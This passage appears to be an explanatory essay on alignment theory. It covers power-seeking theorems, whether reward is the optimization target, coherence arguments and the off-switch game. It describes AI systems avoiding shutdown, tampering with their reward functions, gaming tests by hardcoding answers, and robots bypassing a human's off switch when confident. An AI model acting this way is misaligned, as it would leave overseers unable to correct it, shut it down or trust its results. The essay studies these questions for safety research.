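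Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many different goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. People often confuse the two. An optimal policy by definition does whatever earns the most reward, so it pursues power whenever doing so earns the most reward. Trained agents may have several aims that limit one another. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

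A single reward function can combine all of those aims, so the bank example isn't an objection to describing agents by reward functions. It is an objection to counting every rearrangement equally, because people who choose a reward, or raise a child, strongly favour the arrangements that penalize robbery. Thorstad also points out that the argument for an existential catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he argues that the theorem doesn't establish this.

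*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the idea that power-seeking is useful for a wide range of goals, but describes a different limit. In many situations, the agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that matters for most goals, so knowing that the agent seeks power doesn't help predict what it will do. Knowing this helps more if the agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

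### Turner's change of mind

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach in an online exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. In Ngo's view, the optimal policy for a human being might involve being born with unlimited knowledge, so we can't learn anything about people from it. Ngo was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game StarCraft, wouldn't take over the world, even though Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft.

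Turner answered that optimal agents were a simplified first step, like modeling a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill. Ngo replied that the model in effect gave the cow infinite weight, which would make it swallow the hill. On this view, optimal agents are a different phenomenon from skilled ones, so starting with them doesn't bring a theorist closer to the real case.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo was right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made the research much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a training reward. In a separate essay, Turner regretted spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems.

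### Agents that developers can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from choice A to choice B if, whenever the settings lead to A, a particular swap among them leads to B instead. If n different swaps do this and no two ever produce the same settings, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

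The procedure doesn't have to optimize anything for the theorem to apply. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1, and to safety otherwise, so five of the six numbers lead to survival. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

The conclusion can reverse depending on what an agent's settings refer to. The hero of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. Suppose that "down" is safe and the other four are fatal. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, four times as many settings lead to death as to survival. If it chooses according to rewards for what appears on the screen much later, most settings lead it to take "down", because survival leads to more possible screens. The claim that retargetable agents tend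 to survive is therefore true only of agents whose settings refer to later outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the idea to training algorithms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, explored too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No change to the rewards for items in other rooms could make it go there, so it wasn't retargetable. A better algorithm might find a key in the first room and a sword farther on. If it stays for the key, the key must have the higher reward, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because an algorithm is useful if it can train agents for many different tasks.

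Their argument replaces optimality with an assumption about how training responds to changes in the reward. They also suggest, while calling it speculation, that different rewards would instil different internal goals in advanced agents. The theorem is still a count of settings, and they don't claim that developers choose settings at random. The same flexibility lets a developer redirect an agent towards power or away from it. They say their results would not be a worry in some cases, including that of an AI aligned with human interests.

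### Goals that fit the training data

Even if a developer chooses a good reward, training may not determine which goal the agent learns. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals.

In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end.

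Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives its reward once, while the agent can revisit some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of such a state makes carrying on better than shutting down. None of these states appeared in training, so the swapped reward function fits the training data just as well.

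If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90%. A state counts if the agent can make its discounted number of visits to it greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, this includes any state the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in, and at γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 459 steps.

The result needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list openly.

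- The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal at random, with equal probability, from all the training-compatible ones.
- The agent discounts the future only slightly, and the numbers of states and actions are finite.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.
- No reward is negative.

Dropping the last assumption can reverse the result. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or move in one step to one of two rooms where it can stay. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in any order, staying in a room is always better, because even a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, while shutting down yields at most 3. If the rewards are −1, −2 and −3, shutting down is always better, because it yields −3 at worst, while staying in a room yields −10 at best.

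Choosing evenly among the goals is harder to justify. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and a function that fits the examples could give any answer to the rest, so almost all of the functions that fit are wrong on nearly all sums. The network still learned to add correctly on new problems, which shows that training does not pick evenly from the functions that fit the data.

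Belrose and Pope criticized the different argument that training will probably produce deceptive AI because more goals lead to deception than to honesty. Evan Hubinger, who has defended arguments of that type, agrees that counting functions is invalid but says his own count concerns a network's parameters. Turner doubts that anyone understands those parameters well enough to do the count, and has described the two power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

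The addition example doesn't refute Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because they count goals rather than functions from questions to answers. It does challenge their assumption that all the goals they count are equally likely. Training could favour goals that make an agent avoid shutdown or goals that make it accept shutdown, and we can't determine which by counting goals.

### How policy-gradient training uses reward

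The original power-seeking theorem describes agents that maximize a reward function. This function is easy to confuse with the reward that developers use in training, but Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems usually don't maximize that reward.

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy after each action. The basic version, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, makes the change

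Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to adjust the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the usual reward, and α sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. PPO, a more recent algorithm widely used for language models, refines the same idea.

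Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter, z, and puts rubbish in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). z starts at 0, which makes the probability 50%. With α = 1 and b = 0, a reward of 1 for using the bin raises z by 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second reward raises the probability to 71%. The reward only scales the update. The robot doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the robot has to represent it.

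A planner such as AIXI instead predicts the reward of each possible action before choosing. Suppose that from tomorrow, leaving rubbish on the floor will give a reward of 1 and using the bin will give 0. A planner that learns of this changes its behaviour at once. The robot keeps using the bin until further training changes its habits, which could take a long time if it almost never leaves rubbish on the floor. If the developer has stopped training it, the new rewards don't affect its behaviour at all.

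### Would the robot press the reward button?

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner claims that reinforcement learning does not produce such agents by default.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in the bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns how the button works. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. But it has learned to care about rubbish, and if it took up pressing the button, more rubbish would be left on the floor.

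Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy, which could include pressing the button, but only if the agent tries every action. Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents, because developers won't train an agent in a way that would soon destroy it.

The fact that training selects policies for high reward also doesn't show that trained policies seek reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

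Turner was arguing against a common way of describing reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes it as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that its methods typically create a system that seeks to maximize that signal. The textbook's phrase correctly describes the problem, since reward determines which policy counts as best, but it is a transfer error to conclude from it that a trained network wants reward. Turner admits having believed this while doing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

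In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without giving it a model of the environment to plan with. He had already said in the original text that the choice of algorithm might matter, but he had also told readers to be suspicious of any reasoning based on reward optimization. Readers who applied the essay more widely therefore had some basis for doing so.

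### Objections

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that once a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most plausible if reward and task completion always differ slightly. Suppose human raters give a correct answer 0.8 and a wrong answer that looks more thorough 0.9. An agent that aims for a high rating then scores better than one that aims for the truth, and training reinforces aiming for the rating in every such case.

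Steven Byrnes, who had made a similar point before Turner's essay, preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. He thinks an agent's early experience may lead it to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants the task and understands its own training may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano's argument assumes that training keeps exposing the agent to cases where reward and task differ, and Byrnes replies that a capable agent could prevent this.

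Another objection is that a network trained by REINFORCE may be able to plan even though REINFORCE itself doesn't. Gwern gives the example of a bandit with two levers whose payoffs sometimes swap. If a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, it keeps pulling it after a swap until further training changes its parameters. A network that receives its past pulls and rewards as input may instead learn to switch levers after a few failures, without any change to its parameters.

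Bayes' rule shows why this helps. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the network initially assigns a 1% probability to the levers having just been swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 9. The probability of a swap is 45% after two failures and 88% after three, so the network should switch levers after the third. Training the network with REINFORCE can lead it to behave as though it were doing this calculation.

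So a model-free training algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward and changes its behavior to get more of it. This means we can't infer that a trained system doesn't plan for reward just because its training algorithm doesn't. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the task in a bandit is to get reward, so no choice can separate pursuing reward from doing the task. *Reward is not the optimization target* also explicitly says that reward can become an agent's target.

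Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead with the help of a trained network. Gwern argues that with enough search it would find the moves that actually earn the most reward, so reward is its target. Turner replies that search on the reward itself doesn't account for most of AlphaZero's strength, and that training a network on a signal doesn't show that the whole system pursues that signal. AlphaZero plans with a model of the game, so Turner's current, narrower claim doesn't cover it.

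Chris van Merwijk questioned whether the essay's argument was new. He had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how networks come to have their own goals, and it had already distinguished a trained system's goal from the objective used to train it. Turner replied that the paper's calling the reward function an "objective" obscured what reward does during training. Van Merwijk considered this mostly a matter of terminology, and Turner later agreed that it might be.

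### Cheating on the task and wanting the score

Language models often exploit flaws in how developers score them, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may write a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of computing them, or make the tests too easy, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. Many people have since taken this behavior as proof that reward is the target after all, contrary to Turner's essay.

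In a 2025 reply, Turner argued that the two sides were using "reward" in different senses. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues had used "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, where a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. The other is reward optimization, where it tries to increase the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the number in memory. Turner says almost everything observed so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay wasn't about.

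The distinction is real because a policy can game a specification without representing reward at all. In an experiment Thorstad describes, developers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of a face of the red block. The robot learned to turn the red block on its side instead. Policy-gradient updates can strengthen "turn the block" directly, just as they can strengthen "use the bin". A model that hardcodes answers may likewise have learned to make tests pass, which coincided with getting reward throughout its training.

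The most direct evidence Turner cites is a 2024 Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then tested whether it would change its own reward function. It did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. A system that mainly pursued a high score would presumably have done so much more often, so the result supports Turner. But the rate was not zero, and tampering is only one way to pursue reward. A model could also complete its tasks honestly because it expects this to score well, and Turner says nobody knows how to test reliably for that motive.

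The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think.

Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand badly specified instructions far better than the simple agents in most examples of misaligned goals. That may be right, but a model can understand what people want and still not do it, and a conversation doesn't test what a model does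 when a score depends on its actions.

Turner has given up one of his arguments from 2022, which was that an agent would have to start thinking about reward early in training for reward to become its main goal, but wouldn't know what reward was at that stage. This is reasonable for a robot that learns from scratch. But a language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. It may also have read that clever AI systems always chase reward, and come to behave that way. So Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still thinks ordinary training won't produce it on its own.

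Turner has also said what would refute his view. Someone would have to publish a system that, after standard reinforcement learning, more than 70% of the time and across a wide range of tasks, chose a higher reward signal over completing its task. The system would have to try to influence the signal, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Its developers must not have told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Hardcoding the answers to its tests would not count.

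## Do coherence theorems show that capable agents maximize expected utility?

Much reasoning about advanced AI starts from an agent that maximizes expected utility. The usual argument that real systems will fit this model is that any other agent would waste resources or let others exploit it, and a capable agent wouldn't. Its proponents cite "coherence theorems", a family of results about consistent preferences and beliefs. The theorems are correct, but they apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, which a capable machine might not meet.

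### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known of these results, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms about how an agent compares lotteries:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
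- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

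An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent could get nothing, a bicycle or a car. We set the utility of getting nothing to 0 and the utility of the car to 1. Some chance of winning the car is as good to the agent as the bicycle. If that chance is 30%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. Independence lets us replace the bicycle with a 30% chance of the car inside any lottery, so a coin flip for the bicycle is worth as much as a 15% chance of the car.

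The theorem therefore gives a compact description of an agent's preferences. With ten outcomes, for example, ten numbers fix the ranking of infinitely many lotteries. But the theorem doesn't tell us how the agent chooses. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar point about a hospital administrator who accepts every expense below $500,000 per life saved and rejects every expense above $600,000. If no options fall in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 per life both fit these choices, and the administrator may never have thought of a price.

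Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the axioms don't refer to losses or exploitation either. Connecting the axioms to exploitation takes a separate kind of argument, called a money pump.

### Circular preferences

Yudkowsky imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The seller then offers two free swaps, first to onion and then to mushroom. The customer accepts both and ends up with mushroom again, one penny poorer. The customer's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

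The pump fails if the customer knows all the offers in advance and looks ahead. They can see that if they swapped pineapple for onion, they would then swap onion for mushroom. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they keep the pineapple, and they have paid a penny for something they wanted.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that also works on customers who look ahead. The customer again starts with mushroom. The seller makes three offers in order, and accepting any of them ends the deal:

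1. Pay a penny and keep the mushroom.
2. Swap the mushroom for onion.
3. Swap the mushroom for pineapple.

If the seller got as far as offering pineapple, the customer would accept it. When the seller offers onion, the real choice is therefore between onion and pineapple, and the customer would take the onion. When the seller asks for a penny, the real choice is between onion and keeping the mushroom for a penny. If the customer's preference for mushroom over onion is worth more than a penny, they pay. They could have kept the mushroom for free by refusing everything, but at some point they would have had to act against their preferences.

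### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is easy to overlook because an agent has to choose something even when it has no preference. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. It may be indifferent, as between two pots of ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot then makes it prefer that pot. Or it may have a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this, because the egg and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, yet the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

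Suppose an agent with such a gap owns the egg. It can swap the egg for the album, and then pay a dollar to swap back. It has no preference between the album and the egg, whether or not it has to pay the dollar. If it settles each choice by flipping a coin, it makes both swaps a quarter of the time and ends up with the egg and one dollar less.

The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and never choosing anything worse. Once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

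Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it looks ahead. The rule could force a bad choice only if the agent had turned down some option X and the rule then forbade the better of two remaining options for being worse than X, so that the agent had to take the other. By transitivity, the other option would also be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X if both remaining options were worse.

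Gustafsson had already devised a pump for agents that are cautious about their own future choices. The agent owns the egg and receives four offers in order, each of which ends the deal if it accepts:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the agent reached the offer of the album for $1, it might accept or refuse. Refusing the free album therefore risks paying for the album later and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the free album, so a cautious agent would take it. The agent might also accept or refuse the offer of the egg for $2, since it has no preference between paying $2 for the egg and getting the album for free. Refusing to pay $1 at the start therefore risks paying $2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to paying $1, so a cautious agent pays $1 to keep an egg it already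 owned.

The memory rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't pay $2 for it, and an agent that has refused the free album won't pay for it. So an agent that refuses to pay at the start will get either the egg or the album for free.

Gustafsson excludes the memory rule by assuming that only the options still open should guide a choice, and not those the agent has turned down. This is one of ten assumptions in his argument for completeness, and he defends it at length against the view that agents may stick to earlier plans. Thornley doubts that advanced AI would conform to this assumption, since the memory rule has no downside for an agent with gaps in its preferences and protects it from losses. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on this assumption too.

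### From avoiding losses to having goals

Thornley reconstructs the argument about AI in roughly these steps, the last of which its users typically add:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent it in this way.
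4. Such an AI is likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky's essay argues for something like the first three. He asks what an advanced machine would look like to us if we couldn't see it going round in circles, and offers probabilities and utilities as the one obvious interim answer. He warns that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation and that his demonstrations are not proofs. But he also writes that an agent that doesn't fit expected utility always uses dominated strategies.

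Thornley objects that no theorem shows that capable agents maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the axioms from which they derive expected utility maximization. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. It shows that a rule for choosing actions from observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility maximization solely from avoiding vulnerabilities and overlooked the completeness assumption.

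Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that informal summaries of theorems never list every assumption, so it is unfair to read them as if they did. He also proved a small theorem that an agent nobody can money-pump has no three-step preference cycles. Thornley answered that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. In the end, they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether people had made a serious error.

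The claim that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies is a prediction, whereas Gustafsson writes about what rationality requires. He counts preferences as irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. To apply his conclusion to AI systems, we need a reason to think that something would correct their preferences. An AI that never meets the pizza seller loses nothing by having circular tastes in pizza. In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, although he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about modelling advanced AI.

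Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a superintelligent AI would look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, but argues that this tells us nothing about its behaviour. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximizes this utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function in the same way. Nobody can exploit the robot in any meaningful sense, and it doesn't seek resources or act to survive.

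The construction works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. Omohundro's example of circular preferences was a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. No utility function over cities fits this traveller, but one over whole journeys does, because the traveller may simply enjoy taxi rides.

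If outcomes are histories, every agent maximizes some utility function, so we can't infer anything about its goals from that. The conclusion would be informative if outcomes were things like eggs and albums, but it doesn't follow from avoiding losses unless we also assume completeness. Either way, someone has to argue separately that the AI cares about particular outcomes.

People disagree about whether Yudkowsky missed this. A reviewer of Shah's essay read him as claiming only that an agent that already has goals should maximize expected utility. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky intended.

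Defenders of the argument also say that training supplies what the theorems leave out. Reinforcement learning that scores later results would eliminate a policy that ran in circles, even if the policy maximized some contrived function over histories. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, and Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. But most of the support comes from facts about training, which the coherence theorems don't cover. Applying the power-seeking theorems to trained systems requires similar facts. Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that an agent is competent at many goals instead of deriving goals from coherence.

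Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for a pressure towards goal-directedness, which is a weaker connection than logical entailment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and adds that the pressure acts only on creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences, so it would not act on the twitching robot. An agent that already wants something but pursues it inconsistently might get better at obtaining it by removing the inconsistencies.

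### Giving up independence

Independence raises the same question about remembering the past. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With a utility of 0 for winning nothing, the first preference requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 · u($5 million),

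and the second requires the opposite, as doubling its probabilities shows.

In Yudkowsky's money pump, a coin flip decides whether the agent gets nothing or gets to play, and a switch sets the prize to either a guaranteed $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the flip, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If it gets to play, it pays another penny to move the switch back.

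An agent that foresees the second payment won't make the first, so it loses no money but settles for odds it likes less. If it can stick to a plan, it pays one penny, leaves the switch alone after the flip and gets the gamble it preferred at the start. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. The agent's preference is then about the whole gamble and stays the same throughout. Someone who holds that only the options still open matter will object that, after the flip, the agent turns down a certain $1 million that it would take if offered the same choice afresh. Gustafsson uses the same assumption against the memory rule. Updateless decision theory, which judges whole policies, also rejects the assumption.

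The essay's preferred replacement for expected utility is ergodicity economics, which works out how to evaluate a gamble from how the agent's wealth changes over time. In a standard example, each coin flip raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per flip, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps staking everything loses about 5% per flip in the long run. The example is not by itself evidence against the independence axiom, because an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would also refuse the bet.

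### Would an agent close its own gaps?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has suggested that incomplete preferences might come from subagents that can each veto a trade. For example, suppose an agent keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't trade it for the other. Nobody can money-pump this agent, but no utility function over toppings describes it. It behaves like a committee of two subagents with different tastes. Markets are similar, since a trade goes ahead only if both sides agree. A market can be very hard to exploit and still have no single utility function, because what it does depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

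In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such committees have a reason to change. Suppose a coin flip will bring one of two offers. One gives the pepperoni subagent 3 units of utility and costs the mushroom subagent 1, and the other does the reverse. Each offer would meet a veto, so the committee would gain nothing. If the subagents agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain

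½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

A committee that makes enough of these agreements acts as if it had a single utility function, a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Sami Petersen, who has proved a result about how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, questions whether this shows any pressure on the agent itself. To show such pressure, a critic would need a case where the agent, and not just its subagents, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would have done anyway. In the coin-flip example, an agent that compares whole plans can already see that refusing both offers is worse for both subagents than accepting both. It therefore won't refuse both, but it may still accept both or only one.

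Each of those remaining plans is also one that some utility maximizer would choose. Accepting both offers fits equal weights on the two subagents, and accepting only the one that favours pepperoni fits any weighting that counts the pepperoni subagent more than three times as much as the other. So an agent that knows its options and avoids dominated plans can look like a utility maximizer within one problem even though its preferences still have gaps. It could use different weights in a later, unrelated problem. The more of its future choices it plans together, the less room it has to change weights between them.

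Researchers still disagree about how far real systems would go in that direction. This matters in practice because Thornley has proposed training agents to have deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that they have no preference between being shut down earlier or later. His proposal depends on the gaps surviving as the agents become more capable. Petersen's result shows that agents can keep such gaps without pursuing dominated strategies, but it doesn't show that training would preserve them.

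## Does the off-switch guarantee survive changes to the game?

Designers could give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working, rather than leave gaps in its preferences about shutdown. The reason is that the person holding the switch may know the robot's plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this works in a simple game, but small changes to the game can reverse the result.

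### Why the robot waits

The robot has a plan worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the switch.

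A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone, since it has to make the same choice whatever U is. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

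The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision carries information about U. If lightning pressed the switch at random, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to switching off, which on average can't be better than choosing the better of the two.

A standard shortcut for MDPs fails here for the same reason. An agent that is unsure of its reward function can normally use the average of the possible reward functions instead and behave exactly as before, but only if it can't learn more about the reward. In this example, a robot that used the shortcut would value the plan at −2, switch itself off and miss the 6.

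### Fallible humans and confident robots

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e,

which falls below 0 once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. This robot would then switch itself off. A more optimistic robot would go ahead without asking. If it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so it bypasses any human who errs more than about 2% of the time.

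A robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 gets 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting. It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for one who makes mistakes. Acting without waiting can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

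A constant error rate is a crude model of people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the human allow the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human stops the good plan 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12%, and waiting yields about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any kind of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

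People can also look unreliable when they are not. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually make human raters choose between two answers from a language model. A rater who finds the answers incomparable, like the egg and the wedding album, may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes complete preferences then treats the inconsistency as a mistake, which weakens its reason to defer.

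### What the authors claimed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. They believed this insight would generalize beyond the game, and said that their framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. In CIRL problems, also called assistance games, a robot has to maximize a reward that only the human knows.

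"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that its game has only one round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. It leaves the effects of a wrong model to later work. It also warns that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers can't simply add as much doubt as they like.

The broader lesson that a machine unsure of its goals will accept correction leaves out these conditions, so relying on it for a robot with a wrong model would be a transfer error. Adam Gleave, who has studied how fragile the result is, says that to the best of his knowledge the original authors never believed CIRL solved that case.

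### A robot with the wrong prior over human values

If the robot's prior leaves out the possibility that the plan is worth −20, the robot is certain of +10 and interprets any press of the switch as a mistake. More presses won't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The robot fails despite receiving the evidence it needs, whereas AIXI can fail because a bad prior stops it from collecting the evidence.

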